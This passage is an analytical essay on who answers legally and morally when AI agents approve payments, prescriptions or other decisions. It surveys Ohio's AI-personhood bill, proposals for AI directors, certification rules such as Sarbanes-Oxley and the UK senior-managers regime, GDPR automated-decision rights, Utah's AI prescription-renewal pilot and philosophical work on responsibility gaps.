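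The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it would stop a company from deploying an AI system and then blaming the system for the damage. That loophole may be smaller than the group suggests, since Air Canada tried a similar argument about its chatbot and lost under existing law, though in a Canadian tribunal. The bill would make it more certain that companies can't use this defense in Ohio, and would spare claimants the cost of establishing that in court.

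The bill would do less to identify a responsible person inside a company. Claggett emphasises the human who answers in court, but an owner under the bill can be a corporation. After the $8,000 fraud, the company would be responsible to the supplier, as it probably is already. The bill would not require the company to name an employee who answers for the agent's approvals, so a company could obey the ban on AI officers and still have an approval log that lists only a software account.

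The Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings between 21 October and 13 November 2025 and no vote. Claggett promised amendments, especially to the definition of AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Neither law specifically bans AI officers, though it would be hard for an AI system in either state to hold a position that only a person can hold.

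### The case for AI directors

Some legal scholars would move American law in the opposite direction. Daeenabi would let each corporation choose whether to have AI directors, in addition to human directors and directors that are organizations. Daeenabi argues partly from freedom of contract, saying that the state should need a good reason to stop shareholders who want an AI system on the board. Daeenabi also argues that AI directors could help in ways that human directors cannot, and that amending the statutes would be simple.

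Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, proposes that AI systems serve on boards alongside humans, with full decision-making authority. Kelley suggests three workarounds to use until the law changes: giving the AI system a power of attorney, placing it inside a company that acts as a "wrapper", or amending the bylaws to delegate decisions to it.

Neither a power of attorney, a wrapper company nor a bylaw would put an AI system on a Delaware board. A power of attorney needs a legal agent, and software is not one. A wrapper company cannot be a director because directors must be natural persons. A bylaw is not enough because section 141(a) requires any transfer of the board's powers to be in the charter, and the recipient must be a person.

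Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, makes a bolder prediction about AI, expecting it to acquire self-awareness, agency and general intelligence. Rhee argues that the law could then make AI systems legal persons, as it did with companies. Rhee is more cautious about which businesses they should manage. They could manage private businesses that are not corporations, such as partnerships and limited liability companies, but not corporations, which can do more damage to outsiders. The proposal is a poor argument for making today's AI agents officers because it depends on abilities that an invoice-checking system doesn't need and may never have.

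Rhee proposes a useful test: an AI manager must create more value than the same AI used as a tool. AI directors may not pass it. An AI adviser without a vote can provide most of the benefits Kelley expects, such as better analysis. A vote would add something if human directors tended to ignore unwelcome advice. For instance, an AI director might vote against an overpriced takeover that the chief executive badly wanted. But a board could get much of that benefit by recording the AI's recommendation and requiring directors to explain in writing why they rejected it. The human directors would then be more accountable than if they could point to an AI director's vote.

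An AI director would also raise a problem of independence. If one developer's model sat on the boards of two competing companies, the developer could influence both. US antitrust law generally forbids the same person from being a director of two large competitors. A rule for AI directors would have to settle whether two copies of a model count as the same director, and whether it matters if each company gives its copy different instructions.

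### An officer without assets

Human directors rarely pay large claims out of their own pockets, which weakens the objection that an AI director or officer has no money to pay damages. Companies commonly insure their directors, and few individuals could repay a loss of $50 million. But a human director who avoids paying damages can still lose their job, their reputation or the right to run a company.

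The lack of assets is most dangerous when the whole company has little money. Suppose an automated company has $50,000 and its payment system has a 1% chance each year of causing customers to lose $5 million. The expected harm to customers is $50,000 a year. But the company cannot lose more than the $50,000 it has, so its expected loss is only $500. A check that removed the risk for $10,000 a year would be well worth the cost to society, but the company would save money by skipping it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects human-run companies too, but their managers may pay for the check anyway because they fear prosecution or disgrace.

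One solution is to require more capital. Rhee lists capitalization among the conditions for giving AI managers limited liability, along with federal registration and rules for removing them. In the example, a company that had to hold $5 million would have an expected loss of $50,000, and so a good reason to buy the $10,000 check. Losing the money would matter to the investors but not to the AI system, so capital works as a deterrent only if the investors, or someone they appoint, can change how the system operates. The requirement would also keep many small businesses out of the market.

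Insurance costs less at the outset. The SIMOSO bill would require automated companies above a certain size or level of risk to insure against damage to outsiders, and would let regulators demand capital, a guarantee or insurance in fields such as finance and health. An insurer can insist on checks before it offers cover and raise the premium after a loss. But insurers need past claims to set a fair price, and companies run by AI agents have produced few.

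Ohio's bill would instead let some victims recover damages from the people or companies behind an underfunded business. Victims would have to show that someone had deliberately given the business too little money to pay damages, that its structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that a parent company had controlled the AI system while using layers of companies to shield itself. This could hold a large company liable if it moved its riskiest AI agent into a subsidiary with no assets. It would help less against an honest founder with little money, and victims would have to go to court to find out whether they could recover.

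An AI officer at a large, solvent company poses less risk to outsiders, because the company can compensate them for their losses. The company then bears the loss itself and gains nothing by suing its own software.

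## Laws that require a named person to sign or review

Company law lets most companies use software to approve invoices, but other laws reserve certain decisions for people. The chief executive of an American listed company must personally certify its accounts, and a qualified specialist must certify every batch of medicine made in the EU before it goes on sale. Weaker rules allow a machine to decide but give the person affected a right to human review. Some governments have relaxed these rules, and Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions.

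### Why a law might insist on a person

One reason these laws require a named person is that software is hard to punish. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* reports interviews with 12 pharmacy regulators in Canada and the United States. One regulator said they could not be in the business of "regulating machines, only regulating people".

A chief executive who could go to prison over false accounts is also likely to ask the finance department harder questions. Naming the signer in advance avoids arguments after a loss about who was responsible.

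A court or regulator can punish a signer it can reach, whether or not that person examined the decision. But a signer needs enough time and knowledge to ask useful questions, and the power to refuse. If a law makes someone punishable for a decision without requiring that person to examine it, the approval is only nominal, even though the signer still risks a penalty. Much therefore depends on what each law requires the signer to do before signing.

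### Certifying a company's accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2010), requires a company's principal executive and financial officers, or "persons performing similar functions", to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no material untruth or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, which they must have evaluated within the previous 90 days. FindLaw, a legal information site, takes "reviewed" to mean that the signer has read and understood the entire filing.

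Section 906 requires a second certificate, with criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The Justice Department takes the view, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), that it can also prosecute executives who willfully fail to file the certificate.

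Neither section requires the officers to do the bookkeeping. An AI agent could match every invoice and draft the whole report, as long as the officers then reviewed it. The criminal penalties depend on what the signer knew, which is hard to prove. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud.

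The duty to evaluate controls matters more for AI approvers. An agent that approves most of a listed company's payments is probably one of the controls behind the accounts, so the chief financial officer cannot honestly certify those controls unless someone has tested the agent. Even if the approval log shows only a software account, the chief executive and chief financial officer would still answer for the control system every quarter. They would not answer for each payment, and a single $8,000 fraud would be too small to affect the certificate.

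The AI treasurer in the earlier example could not take over this task, even with the title of chief financial officer. A certificate based on "the officer's knowledge" and enforced by the threat of prison makes little sense coming from software. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives the reports, would probably treat the AI's certificate as missing.

### Senior managers in British finance

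The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people responsible for areas of a business instead of for individual documents. It began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves people for senior roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities, according to Curvestone, an AI vendor. Doyle Clayton, a law firm, says the FCA can fine or ban a senior manager over misconduct in their area, but must first prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The test is what a reasonable manager with the same role and knowledge would have done.

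A case about ordinary software shows how this could apply to AI. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which also supervises banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier that built and ran the system was ready. A manager who accepted an AI vendor's assurances without testing them would be in a similar position.

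The regime therefore resembles the arrangement in which an AI agent approves within limits and a human is accountable for the result. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, consultants at PA Consulting, point out that senior managers never had to do everything personally. The Mills Review, which examined AI in financial services for the FCA, would keep named individuals accountable. Curvestone quotes its call for "progressive adaptation, not wholesale replacement" and adds that none of the firms the review consulted wanted to change the accountability model.

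How much a manager must understand about an AI system is less settled. HCR Law explains in *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts (2026)* that some firms find it unduly burdensome to answer for systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand them. Parliament's Treasury Committee, quoted by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on the level of assurance it expects from managers. Without that guidance, a manager can only guess how much testing counts as reasonable.

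The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out the government and regulators' shared aim of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Under a proposal described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), firms could fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The people in those roles would have the same duties as before.

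### Releasing medicines

EU law requires a medicine manufacturer to employ at least one Qualified Person, normally someone with a degree in pharmacy or a related science and at least two years' practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and tested it according to the law and the medicine's authorisation. They may rely on laboratory results and other people's checks, but only another Qualified Person can certify the batch in their place. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

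AI could do much of the work behind the certificate, such as comparing a batch's test results with those of earlier batches. The EU has drafted rules for this in Annex 22, a planned addition to its guide on good manufacturing practice. Consultation on the draft ran from July to October 2025, according to Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA (2026). For tasks critical to the quality of medicines, the draft allows only AI models that give the same output for the same input, which rules out language models.

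Many respondents to the consultation objected to a ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency is now reconsidering the ban. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes a workshop the agency planned for June and July 2026 to gather expert advice. A software vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still treated the annex as a draft on 19 October. Even a permissive final version could not let an AI system certify a batch, because an EU directive requires a Qualified Person and an annex to the guide cannot override a directive.

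The timing of the signature may be more flexible. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* describes a proposal to consider remote or retrospective certification for medicinal gases, such as hospital oxygen, partly because a Qualified Person is not always available. Certification after release would still identify who was responsible, but it would lose the main advantage of requiring a signature first, which is that it can stop a bad batch from reaching a patient.

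### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant would normally qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

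Guidance from European data protection authorities says that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on each one. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, while the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Without the ruling, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, while SCHUFA denied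 making the decision.

The court based its ruling on real authority, not on whose name was on the refusal letter. The case concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI agent and a manager in one company. If the manager follows the agent's advice on 99% of loan applications, a court might well treat the advice as the decision. The court has not said how strong the reliance must be, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the agent is usually right. A company would be in a better position if it could show what the manager checked and when the manager disagreed.

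Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company could not rely on it if an AI agent rejected its invoice. An employee might be able to rely on it if an agent rejected their expense claim and the sum was large enough to affect them significantly.

### Oversight in the AI Act and platform work

The EU AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

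The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, help decide promotions and dismissals, or assess individuals' creditworthiness. It does not include ordinary invoice approval or code changes. For most listed uses, nobody has to sign each output. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

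These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, an EU employer that uses AI to screen applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR to determine what human involvement is required.

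The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. The worker can demand written reasons and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

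The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the authority to override automated decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for using it. This addresses a weakness in many sign-off rules, since an employee who could lose a bonus for slowing things down will hesitate to disagree with the software. The directive requires platforms to employ enough reviewers, but it cannot give those reviewers more time for each case. Courts have already had to decide how much humans were involved in some dismissals by platforms.

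### Automated decisions by public authorities

Requiring a person to make every decision does not always help the public. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest. An official had entered some details into the system that generated the letter but had not seen the final text. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process as well as a letter announcing it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

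The tax office succeeded in disowning its automated letter, but Air Canada failed in a similar attempt to disown its chatbot's promise. The tax office succeeded because no human had made a decision, even though it had chosen to automate its letters. Some Australian statutes avoid this result by treating a computer's decision as that of a senior official. The official is then legally responsible for the decision, although they may never have heard of the case.

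Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. Tax offices, for example, can issue assessments automatically under the tax code. A taxpayer who wants an official to look at something unusual can describe it in a designated field of the return, which takes the case out of the automatic process.

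Sweden is more permissive. Since 2018 its administrative procedure act has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. The act does not exclude decisions that involve discretion from automation. Local government law used to let committees delegate decisions only to people, which caused difficulties for municipalities that automated welfare claims. A 2022 reform allowed municipalities to automate many of their decisions.

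Finland's reform, in force since May 2023, deals most directly with responsibility. Finnish officials are personally liable for their official acts, and the parliament's constitutional committee had objected that automation could leave nobody liable. An authority can now automate a decision only by applying rules people wrote in advance, and only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already supplied it. Before starting, the authority must formally approve the process and document who is responsible for it. The person affected must normally be able to ask the authority for a free review, unless the decision grants their full request.

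Under the Finnish approach, a person signs off on the process instead of each decision. This would suit a program that pays an invoice when the amount matches the order, because an official can read that rule and predict what the program will do. It would exclude a language model that judges whether a supplier's explanation for a higher price is reasonable. The model's instructions do not determine every result, so nobody can approve its judgments in advance in the same way.

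### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals without the human signature that the law would otherwise require. American laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as the Associated Press explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026). But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

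A patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The original list still had 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), human review decreases in three phases:

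| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau explains that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against a doctor merely for being "the named prescriber", provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

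In phase three, the doctor's approval is therefore nominal by design. A patient could receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who had never seen the request and whom the division had agreed not to discipline for it. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that an AI system produced the renewal, which makes the arrangement less misleading. Recording the AI system as the approver and a particular doctor at Doctronic as its accountable owner, with a duty to monitor it, would be more accurate still.

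The waiver does not stop injured patients from seeking compensation. Under the agreement, they keep their legal remedies against Doctronic, which is fully responsible for operating the system. However, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since listed changes to those terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot, and Nau reports that Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable. The company also has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs.

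In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient and adjust the dose. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good defence of phase one, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction when it objected to the plan to eventually let renewals go ahead without a physician's prior approval.

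Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought the referral was too cautious in about a third of them.

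Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that 97% of the recommendations were approved by at least one physician. This measure is generous because it counts a split between the two physicians as a success for the AI. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They relied on information the AI had collected, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask a question.

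At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. In phase one, a physician can stop all 22 before they reach a pharmacy. In phase three, a random sample of 5–10% would include only one or two of them, and by then the patient might already have collected the medicine. Most of these mistakes might be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements as posing moderate risk at most. It also had no robust evidence yet that patients were benefiting.

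The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, although Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. It is unclear how many cases the company will review in phase two, which is supposed to show whether the system is safe without prior approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a review of every one.

Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 further proposals and an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results. It also raises the possibility of licensing AI systems much as states license doctors, with a supervised "digital residency" before independent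 practice. Regulators could revoke such a licence after a serious mistake, though the loss would fall on the company that owned the system.

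## Arguments that an AI signatory dilutes or clarifies responsibility

Listing the AI system as the approver of Utah's prescription renewals would make the record more accurate, but critics and defenders of AI signatories disagree about how it would affect human responsibility. Critics argue that it dilutes responsibility because the people involved can blame the system, which can't be punished. Defenders argue that it clarifies responsibility because a human signature on a machine's decision already hides who decided. Both sides draw on work about government departments, weapons and aircraft, and some of that reasoning applies poorly to approving an $8,000 invoice.

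### The dilution argument

If an AI agent is the only named approver of a fraudulent invoice, nobody can punish the approver, and finance, IT and the vendor can each blame the agent or one another. Each excuse is partly true, so nobody takes much of the blame or has a reason to act differently next time.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, the other can ask questions and pass judgment, and the first may face consequences. Without possible consequences, he argues, the first party is only supplying information. An AI agent can supply information through its log and answer questions, although a language model's explanation of an approval may not describe what actually produced it. But the agent faces no consequences for a mistake, so a log that lists only the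 agent makes the payment transparent without making anyone accountable for it.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) asks who should answer for a war crime if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers docking the robot's wages, restraining it, shocking it and destroying it. He argues that none of these would punish the robot unless it could suffer in such a way that people would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. By this standard, a company would not be punishing an AI agent by switching it off. This is a demanding theory of punishment. Someone who cares mainly about deterrence would ask only whether the threat changes behaviour, but a company could hardly rely on a threat to make its payment agent check bank details.

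Organizations had trouble locating responsibility long before they used AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which makes the problem worse. If the excuse works for one official, it works for each of the others, and nobody is responsible. An AI agent makes the excuse easier to use, because a manager can say that the software would have paid the invoice anyway.

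Thompson rejects the excuse that the loss would have happened anyway. He counts a person's act as a cause if the result would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient cause. By that test, a manager who approved the invoice helped cause the loss even if the agent would have paid it regardless. Braham and van Hees also think that writers on the problem of many hands conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short (*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, 2009).

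Bovens describes four ways of dealing with the problem of many hands. An outsider can hold the whole organization to account, or its most senior official, or any member of it, or each person for their own contribution. After the invoice fraud, the supplier would take the first approach and claim its $8,000 from the company. Inside the company, Bovens would consider it fairest to judge each person by what they did. But if an AI agent did all the checking, there may be no careless human checker to judge, only people who made decisions about the agent months earlier. The dilution argument therefore depends heavily on whether those decisions gave anyone enough control to deserve blame.

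### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody has enough control over some machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Responsibility requires a person to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that learns while it works has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, and the building's managers did not control those settings either. Matthias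 calls such cases a responsibility gap.

Sparrow reaches a similar result by elimination. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits. The commander who sent it into battle did not choose its targets. The machine cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the blame. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, since someone must be able to answer for every death in war.

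Sparrow's argument seems weaker for a payment agent. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. An agent that matches invoices to orders under a $10,000 limit is like artillery, since the company picks the task and accepts a known risk of error. An agent told to "manage our suppliers", which decides whom to pay late and whose explanations to believe, is closer to the weapon that worries Sparrow. Finland's law on automated decisions similarly excludes cases that need individual judgment.

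A company can also test an agent on thousands of old invoices, with some fakes mixed in, provided that the agent's model does not change afterwards. Matthias would not accept the resulting error rate as an answer, because it does not guarantee that any particular decision will be right, but that standard is too strict for business. A bank manager who loosens the lending rules cannot predict which borrowers will default, but is still responsible for the rise in defaults.

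Thompson's view of ignorance supports the bank. In that view, executives cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the exact one. Fraudsters often change the bank details on real invoices, so a head of accounts payable who lets an agent pay new accounts without a phone call to confirm them cannot plead ignorance when one belongs to a fraudster. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the related argument that commanders can have enough control over a military robot to be responsible for the harm it does.

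Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also sceptical, and challenges those who worry about gaps to explain more precisely when they occur and why they would matter. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody who understands the two words could be indifferent to a responsibility gap, just as a calamity that bothers no one makes no sense. But this is mostly an argument about words. A finance director deciding whether to pay for human checks needs to know what harm the gap would cause, such as losses that nobody tries to prevent or victims who get no explanation.

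Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to an older philosophical dispute about the importance of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If responsibility is mainly about whom people may fairly resent, a payment that no human examined may leave a real gap. If it is about who must compensate the victim and prevent a repeat, the company can fill most of the gap by assigning those duties in advance.

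### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A manager who must dismiss one of two equally good employees may feel guilty for years, and passing the choice to a colleague would only pass on the guilt. Danaher argues that giving the choice to a machine does less harm, provided that people accept that nobody will then bear full responsibility for it.

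Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the invoice, because that choice isn't tragic. The company should not have paid, and a phone call would have shown why. Most refunds and code changes also have better and worse answers that someone can check. The argument fits the dismissal better, but the dismissed employee may care more about having someone to question than about the manager's peace of mind. The manager also has a selfish reason to call a merely embarrassing choice tragic. Danaher is writing more about moral responsibility than legal liability, as a review in Jotwell points out, so even a welcome responsibility gap would not excuse an employer from following employment law.

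### The clarity argument

Critics of AI signatories usually want a human to approve each decision. Sparrow, who helped popularize the idea of a responsibility gap, doubts that this is a complete solution. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot relies on these icons to decide whether to fire. If an icon is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot should take the blame. An accounts payable manager who approves every invoice that software has marked with a green tick is in much the same position.

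Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misunderstood the situation and stalled the plane. News reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the sensors, which Airbus was already replacing on other planes of the same model. Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount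 of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Approval software can have the same flaw. If a company considers the system sound as long as a manager can reject each payment, every fraud that gets through will look like the manager's fault. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor core, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. Similarly, a manager's screen may show a green tick but not the supplier's new bank account, and the log will still record the manager as having approved the payment.

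Under the clarity argument, the log would be more accurate if it listed the agent as the approver, because the agent decided, and named an accountable owner, because that person set the agent's limits and could have changed them. The manager would no longer take the blame for the agent's decision. After the fraud, an investigator would ask why the agent could pay new bank accounts, which is a more useful question than why a tired manager missed one invoice in three hundred.

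Elish's cases don't prove that this would work. She studies how the press and the public assign blame, not who is legally liable, and she chose accidents in which she thinks they misplaced it. The pilots and operators also made real mistakes. Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest human, either. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got most of the blame. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because investigators had identified the cause before the accidents became public. A signature makes it harder to plead ignorance, since it implies that the signer did know.

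Thompson gives stronger support for naming an owner. He thinks organizations should spend less effort dividing blame for past disasters and more on choosing specific people to watch for flaws in how the organization works. If these overseers fail to correct a flaw, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. He criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it recommended reforms but deliberately avoided judging any individual. An investigation of an AI approver could easily make the same mistake by describing the software at length without identifying who left it running.

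The overseers need both knowledge and independence, and Thompson admits that these conflict. The head of accounts payable knows how suppliers behave and which invoices are unusual. But if the company also judges the head on how fast it pays suppliers, the head has a reason not to send more payments to a human. An internal auditor would be more independent but know less.

The owner could also become a new crumple zone. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office, even without any other causal link to its actions. Consent makes the blame less unfair, at least if the person was free to refuse, but a junior manager who has to accept the role to keep a job has little freedom to do so. Consent alone also doesn't prevent fraud if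 the owner has no power over the agent.

The clarity argument also does not quite prove that the agent should be the named approver. A company could keep the manager's name and also record what the agent recommended, what the manager opened and for how long. That record would be just as accurate. It would also show that the manager had spent four seconds on the payment, and the embarrassment might lead the company to drop the manager's signature anyway.

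### The value of a formal right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a model in which a formal right to decide can give its holder little control. A principal, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate, such as a division manager, must choose one project or none. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each may or may not find out, and they do not always want the same project. Whoever has formal authority makes the final decision, but a person who knows nothing about the projects does best to accept the other's proposal. So if the principal has formal authority but only the subordinate knows which projects are good, the subordinate has real authority.

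The model uses four quantities to work out what the principal can expect:

- B is her profit from the project she likes best.
- E is the probability that she finds out what each project is worth.
- e is the probability that the subordinate finds out.
- α (alpha) measures how far their interests agree. If the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, she expects αB.

If she keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite project whenever she is informed. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she expects

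EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she delegates formal authority, the subordinate picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and takes her suggestion only when he is not. She then expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Suppose that B is 100 and α is 0.8, and that the principal is busy, so E is only 0.1, while e is 0.9. The two arrangements differ in only one of the four possible cases:

| Who is informed | Probability | Her profit if she keeps authority | Her profit if she delegates |
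|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 100 | 80 |
| Only the subordinate | 0.81 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the principal | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected profit | | 74.8 | 73 |

Keeping the formal right to refuse is worth only 1.8. In general it is worth Ee(1 − α)B, so it matters only when both sides are informed and want different things. A manager who properly checks one payment in ten has the formal right to refuse all of them but rarely uses it. This supports the clarity argument, because a reader can learn almost nothing about who controlled the result from the name in the log.

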